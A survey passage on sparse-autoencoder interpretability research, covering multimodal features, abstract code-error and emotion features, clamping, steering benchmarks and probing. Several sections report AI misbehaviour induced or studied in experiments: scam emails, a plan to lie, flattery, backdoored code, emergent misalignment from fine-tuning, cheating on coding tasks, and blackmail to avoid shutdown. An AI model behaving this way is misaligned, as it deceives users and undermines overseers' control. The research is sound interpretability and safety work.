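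Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of the split between image and text features by classifying pictures. They computed the feature strengths for a picture and for captions naming each possible class, then chose the caption whose strengths were most similar to the picture's. If the split were complete, no picture would share a feature with any caption, and this method would do no better than chance. With an ordinary TopK autoencoder and ten classes, it was right 66% of the time, so the split is only partial. Using CLIP's own embeddings instead gave the right answer 92% of the time.

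Their remedy is to train on pairs. If z_i is the strength of feature i on a picture and w_i is its strength on the matching caption, the loss adds

λ (√(z_1² + w_1²) + √(z_2² + w_2²) + …)

to the errors in rebuilding the two embeddings. Suppose the picture activates one feature at strength 1 and the caption activates a different one at strength 1. The sum in brackets is then 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same feature, it is √2, or about 1.41, so training favours sharing. The full method also hides the same random selection of features from both members of a pair at each training step, which forces them to choose from the same remaining features.

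| Number of classes | CLIP embeddings | Ordinary autoencoder | Group-sparse autoencoder with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 66% | 84% |
| 100 | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 30% | 37% |

The method also helped with CLAP, a similar model for sound and text. An ordinary autoencoder identified the genre of a piece of music 38% of the time, while the group-sparse version without hiding did so 71% of the time, about the same as CLAP itself.

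The split also affects how researchers name features. A common shortcut is to name an image feature after the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding is closest to its direction. Kaushik and colleagues used this method to explain a classifier that detects blonde hair in photographs. The most influential concepts included "cactus" and "heron" with the ordinary dictionary, but were mostly phrases about blonde women with the group-sparse one. These phrases also showed that the classifier relied on gender.

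An autoencoder that uses matching pursuit can also reduce the split. It chooses features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next, whereas an ordinary encoder computes every feature's strength at once. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Costa and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of autoencoder learned more features shared by images and text. One possible reason is that it can first subtract whatever marks an embedding as an image or a caption, leaving remainders that are more alike. The amount of sharing found in the same embeddings therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder.

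### One shared direction or two

The modality split has two possible explanations. CLIP may represent a concept in one direction for images and another for text, in which case the autoencoder is right to learn two features. Or CLIP may have a single direction for both, which the autoencoder divides because its training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few features.

Kaushik and colleagues lean towards the second reading and support it with a theorem. Suppose a fully split dictionary exactly rebuilds the embeddings of n pictures and their captions, and each picture's embedding points in a broadly similar direction to its caption's. Then another dictionary exists that also rebuilds them all, with at most one more active feature per embedding, and in which every picture shares a feature with its caption. A split dictionary is therefore not the only solution. But the new dictionary may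 have up to n extra features, each serving a single picture and its caption, so the theorem does not show that a compact dictionary of shared concepts exists.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue for the first reading by comparing feature directions. They trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, so no feature had to serve both. They then paired features that tended to be active on the same captioned pictures and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair's decoder directions.

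In CLIP and three similar models, features that were active together more consistently also pointed in more similar directions, but even the best-matched pairs generally did not align exactly. The image and text features for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees, and those for policemen had a similarity of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Random directions would have a similarity close to 0, so the two features in each pair are clearly related.

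Lee and colleagues also show why this produces a split. If a dictionary has room for two features per concept, it can rebuild both directions accurately by learning each one. Replacing them with a single feature halfway between leaves an error in each modality equal to

(1 − ρ) / 2

of the squared strength, where ρ is the cosine similarity. For baseball that is (1 − 0.58) / 2, or 21%. If ρ were 1, merging would cost nothing.

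Artificial embeddings with known directions allowed a more direct test of the two readings. When the image and text directions were identical, a single autoencoder for both did better than two separate ones, each half its size. When the directions were close but different, the single autoencoder tended to merge them and its errors grew. Training for reconstruction alone handled truly shared directions well in this simplified setting, which is evidence against the idea that the objective by itself causes the whole split.

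The theory assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same strengths, but a real caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. Some of the measured distance could also come from the autoencoders, since two dictionaries trained separately can learn somewhat different directions even from similar data. Comparing two dictionaries trained on different sets of images would show how large this effect is. The similarity of 0.58 between the image and text baseball features would be strong evidence of separate directions if the baseball features in the two image dictionaries had a similarity of 0.95, but very little evidence if they only reached 0.6.

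Another test is whether forcing features to be shared makes reconstruction worse. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, adding the group-sparse penalty raised the reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.105. The penalty may have merged different directions, but it also grows with feature strength and so causes shrinkage, which would raise the error even if the directions were identical. Fixing the merged directions and refitting the strengths without the penalty would separate these effects.

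Their own alternative keeps the separate dictionaries and matches the features afterwards. It ranked the right caption for a picture first 16% of the time, compared with 7% for the group-sparse autoencoder and 6% for an ordinary shared one. The group-sparse version was slightly better at classifying ImageNet pictures, at 27% to 25%. These scores are useful for choosing a tool, but they can't be used to decide between the two readings, because matching features afterwards works whether or not their directions coincide.

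The readings are also less opposed than they sound. Two directions with a similarity of 0.58 can be written as

image direction = 0.89 u + 0.46 v

text direction = 0.89 u − 0.46 v

where u is the direction halfway between them and v is at right angles to it. Most of each direction is shared, and the rest depends on the modality. An autoencoder that learns two features has described this structure accurately, but it has hidden the shared part. One that learns only u has kept the shared part and lost the difference.

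This could also explain why Templeton and colleagues found shared features so readily, since their dictionaries had no image features to compete with the text ones. Suppose Claude represented a picture of the bridge in a direction with a similarity of 0.58 to the text direction. An encoder list pointing along the text direction would still give 58% of its usual reading, which would often be enough to overcome the bias, so the feature would be active on both text and images even though their directions differed. The 0.58 comes from a different kind of model and is only illustrative, but a feature's activity on images does not establish that Claude has a single direction for the bridge.

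There is less evidence about directions in models that read images through a language model. Lee and colleagues did not test directions. The failed attempt to steer LLaVA-NeXT with class names is the closest to a direct test, and it favours separate directions for text and images in the layers where image tokens still matter. However, a class name alone may be a poor source for a direction. A fairer test would average the activations over many sentences about pizza, add the result to the image tokens and check whether the model starts describing a pizza.

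## Evidence from concrete instances and abstract ideas

Researchers describe some features as abstract, in at least three senses. A feature may represent an abstract idea, such as inner conflict or sarcasm. It may cover many forms of one thing, as when a feature for code errors is active on both a misspelt variable and a division by zero. Or it may be active on both an instance of something and a discussion of it, such as a program with a security flaw and an article about security flaws.

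A feature can be abstract in one sense but not another. For example, a feature active only on the word "dilemma" concerns an abstract idea, but it is as narrow as a feature for the word "spoon". Templeton and colleagues reported all three kinds of abstraction in Claude 3 Sonnet. They ran their most careful tests on computer code, where it is usually clear whether something is an error.

### Errors in code

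The first test used a short Python function that should add two numbers, "left" and "right", but misspells the second name as "rihgt". One feature in the million-feature dictionary was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. The text contained no error message, so the feature was not responding to the wording of one. Templeton and colleagues then varied the text to rule out narrower explanations.

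| Text | Was the feature active? | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | Yes | It responds only to Python |
| "turn rihgt" in English walking directions | No | It responds to typos, or to these letters |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes | It responds only to misspelt names |
| A request to print a message −1 times | Yes | It responds only to misspelt names |

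In ordinary text, the feature was also active on programs that added a number to a piece of text, wrote to an invalid memory address or asserted that 1 equals 2.

In most of these cases an error message would come next, so the feature may only predict error messages. The request to print a message −1 times is evidence against this, because Python runs it without an error and prints nothing. But this evidence is weak, since the model may wrongly predict an error. A better test would be a function called "add" that subtracts, which gives wrong answers without raising an error.

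Clamping the feature showed that it also affects what the model writes. With correct code and the feature at three times its maximum activation, the model predicted an error message falsely saying that Python cannot add two integers. With the misspelt code and the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output 3, as if nothing were misspelt. When the prompt ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model instead rewrote the function with the correct spelling. This correction is hard to explain if the feature only predicts error messages, although the result depended on the details of the prompt.

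Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the code error feature covers every error, and they suspect that other features represent particular kinds of error. They also found evidence that features this broad are unusual. Their features for Python syntax elements carried over somewhat to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, which is much less similar. They guessed that more abstract features would be more likely to span many languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

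This may be partly because the team picked the syntax features mainly for being active on Python. A fairer test would be to translate whole programs into Haskell and count the features that both versions activate, as researchers have done with paragraphs in English and Chinese.

### Addition

Another feature in the same dictionary is active on functions that add. The name "bar" doesn't indicate what a function does, but the feature was active on it when an earlier line defined the function as x + y, and inactive when the definition was x * y.

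A plus sign earlier in the text might be enough to produce this result, so a stricter test used two programs that each defined a function "foo" that adds and a function "goo" that multiplies. In one program "bar" called "foo", and in the other it called "goo". The feature was active on "bar" only in the first. Both programs contained a plus sign and differed only in which function "bar" called, so the model must have computed what "bar" does from that call.

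To test the feature's effect, Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. It normally answered 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The feature was also among the ten with the strongest estimated effect on the output when the model worked through code that did add. These experiments all used Python functions, so they don't show whether the feature is active outside code, such as when someone adds up a restaurant bill.

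### From people to inner conflict

Most of the features in the survey are less surprising. Features for famous people, including Margaret Thatcher, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin, are active on descriptions of the person and the relevant history. Features for countries such as Rwanda and Iceland are often active on descriptions of the country as well as on its name. The feature for California is most active on the text after the word "California", so it seems to represent the subject of the passage more than the word.

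Several features are each active at a particular position in a list, whatever the item is. This held for lists of numbers, letters and first names. The features were inactive on the first line of the test, probably because the model could not identify the text as lists until the second line.

Other features cover broad categories or abstract ideas. The transit infrastructure feature is active on both ferries and tunnels, which share a purpose but look nothing alike. The inner conflict feature, like the immunology one, has related features around it. Features for balancing trade-offs are close to those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and farther from those for guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle. These neighbours show that the dictionary contains many related ideas, but not that the immunology or inner conflict feature is itself broad.

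A feature is better evidence of abstraction when it is active before any of the expected words appear. In one example, the model read that John wanted to be alone and had to complete the sentence "John feels". A feature for sadness was active on those two words, although the text had not mentioned sadness. That feature and one for wanting to be alone had the largest effects on whether the model preferred "sad" to "happy". A feature for the word "alone" was also strongly active but was less useful for explaining the model's answer.

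### Insecure code and prose about insecurity

The unsafe code feature is the main example of a feature that responds to both instances of a concept and discussion of it. The search that found the feature used only programs, so the search can't explain why the feature was also active on prose about security vulnerabilities. The same dictionary has a separate feature for the word "vulnerability" in discussions of security, which suggests that the unsafe code feature represents more than the word.

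With the unsafe code feature set to five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, which is a classic security flaw. The program also never released the memory. A feature that is active when text discusses unsafe code can therefore also cause the model to write unsafe code.

The evidence from the backdoor feature is more mixed. The feature activates on both discussions of hidden ways into a computer system and pictures of concealed devices. Clamping it made the model write a program with a real backdoor, but the program contained names such as "socket_backdoor", which a real attacker would be unlikely to choose. Clamping seems to have introduced the vocabulary people use to discuss backdoors as well as a backdoor itself.

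Something similar happened with a feature for awareness of gender bias in professions. When asked to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question, the model normally gave some examples with "she" and some with "he". With the feature set to five times its maximum, the model repeated the stereotype by giving only "she", but also commented on it by adding that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession.

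Templeton and colleagues write that their features often respond to both abstract discussion and concrete examples of a concept, but they give no count and describe these observations as very preliminary. They hope that a dictionary trained on text that discusses a danger would also detect real cases of it, since discussions are much easier to collect.

### Deception, flattery and the assistant

The same study found features related to deception, flattery and the model's picture of itself. The team found many of them using sets of prompts on themes such as AI systems that pretend to be good. The results included features for secrecy, biding one's time and people who reveal their true goals after some triggering event. The last feature was active on a passage about companies that add advertisements once they dominate a market, and on another about prosecutors who break their word after a confession.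 The two passages share a pattern of behaviour but few obvious words.

The dictionaries also have separate features for fawning praise and sarcastic praise. Both kinds of praise use much the same vocabulary, so this is some evidence that the features depend on how the speaker means the words. Setting the fawning praise feature to five times its maximum made the model congratulate a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" and call the user an unmatched genius. Without this change, the model pointed out that the phrase is old.

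Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do because the word stays in its input. The model replied that it had forgotten the word. Among the features active just before this reply, the team noticed one for inner conflict. When they raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect. The inner conflict feature's top examples are about people in dilemmas, so it may represent the same idea when applied to the model's own situation. But this evidence comes from one prompt, and the team chose the feature from a list of active ones because it seemed relevant.

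The search using prompts that asked the assistant about itself found features for ghosts and robots, as well as for being trapped, service work and AI that threatens humanity. Another feature, for dialogue and assistants in ordinary text, was active on a wide range of prompts in Claude's chat format, even though the dictionary's training data did not include that format. When this feature was set to minus two times its maximum and the model was asked who it was, it said it was a person who was there to help.

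Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into such features. A model may use a feature about emotions when it explains that it has no emotions, or one about dangerous AI when it explains that its training was meant to make it harmless. They also distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. If a model is trained on many stories, its training data will include betrayal and killer robots, so we should expect it to have features for them.

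### Persona features in GPT-4o

To connect such a feature to a model's behaviour, researchers need a case where the behaviour has changed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), studies such a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning the model (training it further) on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning it on bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance. After this training, the model suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for quick ways to make money.

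They looked for the cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions and calculated for each feature i

Δ_i = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They averaged each feature's increase over nine models, each fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers in a different subject, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increase. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, graded the answers, and kept the ten features that most increased misalignment. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment.

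The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activation, and another of the final ten ranked 573rd, so the increase alone is a poor guide to a feature's effect. Wang and colleagues call the strongest feature the "toxic persona" feature. The ordinary text that activates it most is mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activation perfectly separated these models from the others. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their test.

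Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. One is most active on long passages of sarcastic advice, one on sarcasm in reported speech, and one on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In a collection of chats, all three were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. An instruction to be sarcastic isn't sarcastic, so these features are active on both sarcasm and direct references to it. Their directions are more similar to each other than random directions are, but far from identical, so the dictionary has no single feature for sarcasm.

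These features are often active on words that have no obvious connection to the concept. Many seem to represent a property of a whole passage, such as its tone. This makes it less likely that they simply match words, but it also makes their labels harder to check. One of the ten features is labeled "misc. fiction/narration", which barely describes a concept.

The labels do predict some differences in behaviour. The feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, which also gave more satirical or absurd answers. A feature for understatement was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. Adding the toxic persona direction led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm directions did increase factual errors.

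This was a relatively easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a grading model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. In a follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) add that the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and that the method needs two closely related models to compare.

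Their alternative is a form of attribution and needs only one model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer:

δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

As in the formula for Claude 3 Sonnet, the estimate multiplies a feature's presence by the effect of a small change. But here g describes the effect on the loss for a whole answer, and presence is how far the activation a at one prompt token exceeds the average activation ā along the feature's direction. The estimate is averaged over the prompt's tokens, and features are ranked by the difference in this average between the two answers.

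Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this method to a model that had become broadly misaligned and to one that agreed too readily with users' beliefs. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and adding its direction to well-behaved models produced more of either behaviour than any other feature they tested. Its top examples are long political arguments, so a researcher who read only those might have labelled it "political commentary", which is narrower than the concept. They named it the "provocative" feature because the text it produces is provocative and extreme, whatever the subject.

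### Concepts and the words that go with them

A feature can also seem abstract because certain words tend to occur together. Text about grief often contains "funeral", "tears" and "loss". A feature that only added up such words would be active on most sad passages and would probably be labeled "sadness". Checking more sad passages that contain these words would not reveal the mistake.

Two kinds of test can show whether a feature responds to meaning or to particular words. Researchers can change the meaning while keeping nearly all the words, for example by making "bar" call a different function, or they can express the same meaning in different words, for example by writing the same error in Scheme. Code is well suited to both tests, but Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also applied them to ordinary prose in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study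 of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that represent 171 emotions, from "blissful" to "vindictive".

They did not use a dictionary for the main study, although dictionary features played a part in early exploration. Instead, they had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, with instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. For each emotion e, they then calculated

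v_e = m_e − m̄

where m_e is the average activation over the stories for that emotion and m̄ is the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most. The results are therefore directions and not dictionary features. This approach can find only the concepts on the researcher's list, so it could not have turned up an unexpected one, as happened with inner conflict.

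A story that leaves out the word "sad" can still contain "tears" and "funeral", so the stories alone don't show whether the 171 directions represent emotions or only words associated with them. The arrangement of the directions doesn't show this either. Their main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, but Sofroniew and colleagues would expect a similar result from a simple model of word meanings.

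A better test used two versions of a cheerful message from someone who has taken the painkiller Tylenol and is no longer in pain. They differed only in the dose, which was 1,000 mg in one and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. The "terrified" direction showed no clear difference between them in the early layers, but in the later layers it was much more active for the higher dose, especially just before the model's reply. All the emotional words in the message are positive, so the model must have combined the number with knowledge about the drug.

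Negation gave a similar result. In the early layers, an emotion's direction was about equally active at the emotion word whether the statement affirmed the feeling or negated it. By the late layers, its activation had fallen to almost zero in the negated statements. The same direction can therefore track a word in one layer and the meaning of the sentence in another, so anyone claiming that a concept is abstract should specify the layer.

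The directions also affect behaviour even without emotional language. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Raising its activations along the "desperate" direction from well below normal to well above normal increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated with no visible desperation in its reasoning. This is hard to explain if the direction only makes certain words more likely.

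Sofroniew and colleagues write that their results concern representations of emotion concepts and don't show that the model has subjective experience. The same directions are active whether the emotion belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. They tend to reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no direction that tracks one character's mood throughout a conversation.

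To search for such a direction, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, including when the character hid it or talked about something else. On new artificial dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on a large collection of ordinary documents it was barely active, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. It had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues, which could not be discovered by testing it on more of them.

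## Experiments that switch features on and off

Examples of text that activates a feature can't show whether the model uses that feature. To find out, researchers change the feature's activation while the model runs. In one such experiment, this made Claude 3 Sonnet report errors in correct code.

### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues first split the activation x into two parts,

x = x̂ + e

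where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and e is the error, meaning everything the reconstruction misses. They set one feature to a chosen value v, leave the other features and e as they were, add everything up again and run the remaining layers on the result. The reconstruction is a sum with one term per feature, so only one term changes, and the new activation is

x′ = x + (v − f_i(x)) d_i

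Clamping a feature moves the model's activation vector along a single direction, d_i. Suppose the feature's highest strength in the training data is 6, and it is inactive on the current token. Clamping it at its maximum adds 6 d_i, and clamping it at ten times its maximum adds 60 d_i. Clamping it at a negative value subtracts the direction, although the encoder never produces negative strengths. Templeton and colleagues made the change at every token.

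The error may contain up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so removing it would change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times its maximum, and the value that worked differed from feature to feature. At about 100 times the maximum, the model usually broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because related features are normally active together, so a single feature has to be exaggerated to make up for the others.

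This may be right, but it weakens the evidence. Clamping a feature at ten times its maximum gives the later layers an activation unlike any that ordinary text produces, and they may process it differently. A strong effect therefore shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that it does so in ordinary use. However, the labels came from text on which the features were active, and the team clamped the features on prompts where they were inactive, so a badly wrong label would be unlikely to predict what the model then wrote about.

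### Golden Gate Claude

With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a model with this feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge, and its love story was about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model in which the cook wipes away any fog and pours melted chocolate over the bridge, which stays open to pedestrians.

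Anthropic said that the model had no hidden instruction to play a bridge and no extra training. The demonstration is good evidence that one of the dictionary's directions controls a topic. It is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because the feature is also active when an unmodified Claude reads about the bridge, yet the unmodified model does not claim to be a bridge.

Clamping a feature for scam emails to ten times its maximum activation made the model write an email asking for $1,000,000, although it normally refused to write such emails. When a feature for secrecy was clamped to five times its maximum, the model's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. At 20 times its maximum, a feature for hatred and slurs made the model alternate between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it, so clamping this feature evidently did not stop the model from objecting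 to such language.

Templeton and colleagues chose these examples and reported no overall success rate. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique written when their paper came out, argues that cherry-picked demonstrations are useful science but don't show that the features are competitive with other methods. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on social biases, describes the original experiments as qualitative.

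### Ablation and attribution

Ablation means setting an active feature to zero. It avoids the problem of extreme values, because nearly every feature is at zero on any given token anyway. Templeton and colleagues used it to look for the intermediate steps in completing this sentence:

"Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is"

The model gives the correct answer, Sacramento, which requires linking a basketball player to a state and the state to its capital. The team compared the model's score for "Sacramento" with its score for "Albany", the most likely alternative among single-token capitals. They set one feature to zero at one token, ran the rest of the model and recorded how much the gap between the two scores shrank, which is the ablation effect. For example, if the gap fell from 3.0 to 1.8, the ablation effect would be 1.2.

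Ablation needs a separate run for every active feature at every token. Attribution, the linear estimate that researchers also use to search for features, is much faster because a single calculation covers them all.

The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attribution, in a slightly different order. Someone looking only at the most active features would probably have missed several of them, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features.

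These features might have mattered only because the sentence was about a Californian athlete. To check, the researchers instead asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The features for California and Los Angeles now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to work out the state.

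Across this prompt about the capital and the earlier one about John's sadness, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with ablation effects, and activation had one of about 0.12. Two prompts are a very small sample, but if the figure for activation is even roughly typical, the most active features are a poor guide to what the model is using.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with some words other than "Albany", the top features had more to do with trivia questions or places in general. This is partly because anything that raises the scores of both words equally cancels out. Comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany" therefore isolates whatever favours California's capital, while comparing it with a word that isn't a city also brings in whatever makes the model name a city at all. On some other prompts, the method found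 mostly features for the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps took place in layers the dictionary did not cover.

Ablation can also miss features that matter. If two features both represent that the state is California, removing either one may barely change the output because the other remains.

### Steering without a dictionary

Even if a feature affects the output as its label predicts, a simpler method might find an equally good direction. Templeton and colleagues tested this on seven concepts for which clamping had worked and one or two examples were enough to find the feature. They compared each feature with a steering vector, the direction obtained by subtracting activations on the same few examples. They added this vector to the model's activations, adjusting its scale by hand.

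The vectors worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, flattery, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The comparison favoured the features, because the team included only concepts for which clamping the feature had already worked.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote 72 texts containing each concept, and the Gemma models, without steering, wrote 72 ordinary replies for contrast.

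To test steering, they had the models follow everyday instructions while each method tried to work the concept into the reply. A language model rated the reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (a), followed the instruction (b) and was fluent (c). The overall score was

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A reply that is about nothing but the bridge and ignores the instruction gets 0, so this is a harsher test than Golden Gate Claude had to pass.

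The detection test measured how often each method scored a text with the concept higher than one without it. Random guessing would be right half the time. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The scores below are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
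| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Feature that best detects the concept in the training texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

Simple subtraction did better than the features at both detection and steering, and prompting was far ahead at steering. The linear classifier was one of the best detectors but was worse at steering than the features. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

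In the two rows for features, using the training texts instead of the published labels to pick the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore usually contained a feature that tracked the concept better than the one chosen by its label. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak scores partly to the labels, which they say lean towards single tokens and miss abstractions. However, counting words did almost as well, at 0.914, so tracking these concepts took little more than vocabulary.

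The better detector was also slightly worse at steering. A feature that is good at detecting a concept is evidently not always good at making the model express it.

Prompting is an awkward baseline here because chat models are trained to follow instructions. Its high score is a good reason to use prompts to get a model to talk about baseball, but it is little evidence for or against a feature representing baseball.

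### Choosing features that steer

Much of the response to AxBench has concerned how to choose which feature to steer with. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start from the tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. A feature has a high input score if it is active on those tokens, and a high output score if turning it up makes the model write them. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This could explain why choosing the feature that best detected a concept didn't help in AxBench.

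Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published labels with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They matched features to tags by comparing how often each feature was active in a post with whether the post had the tag. Their matching score penalised false alarms heavily, so a feature could miss many relevant posts and still score well. They kept the 50 best matches that passed a minimum output score and found the best steering strength for each.

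On the larger Gemma 2 model, the features for several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6, but less well than prompting. Removing the requirement for a minimum output score made only a modest difference, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because the rest of their selection depends only on when a feature is active. This result also doesn't fit well with the results for input and output scores.

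This comparison favors the features because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, while the new scores came from tags that already matched a feature well. Prompting also did better with the new tags, probably because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which simpler tags alone would not explain. Their results show that well-chosen features can steer effectively, but not how often a dictionary contains a good feature for a concept picked in advance.

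*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy for steering. Features whose directions were close to a trained classifier's direction steered about equally well, which suggests that several features may share one concept's effect.

Features that look alike can have different effects when suppressed. In the Anthropic paper *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the color of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. The two were in similar layers, activated most strongly on similar text and made similar tokens more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

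The two features connect to different later features. The one that affected the first answer connects to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other connects mostly to features for hex codes, which web designers use to write colors as digits and letters. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So a feature that has no effect on one answer about green can still change another.

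They tested the idea on 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
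|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the tokens it raises | 0.446 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples alone were barely better than guessing. Goel and colleagues tested only ten groups and deliberately chose features that looked alike, so examples may still be useful in general. The connections helped but left most of the problem unsolved. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

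The same distinction appeared among features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant facing shutdown could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refused. Turning up one feature made it blackmail, but turning up the other candidates did not. Judging by the features' connections, the effective one led to acting on desperation, while the others led to discussing it. So a feature that is active on desperate text may contribute to desperate behaviour or only to descriptions of it, and its top examples may not show which.

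### Detecting known concepts

An autoencoder's encoder is essentially a large set of detectors, so one might expect features to do best at detection. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token and another on the feature strengths computed from those activations. They also tried small training sets, wrong labels and tasks where one answer was much rarer than the other.

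The classifiers that used features did not do better overall in any of these settings. They did better on some individual tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no way of combining the two kinds of classifier that consistently beat combinations of ordinary ones. Features had also seemed promising for finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns in a dataset, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted autoencoders to do better, and that good results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

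In hindsight, this could have been expected, because an autoencoder computes its features from the activation. The features can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they leave some out. They could still have helped by making the useful information easier to find. For example, a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features might be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so work better on unfamiliar text.

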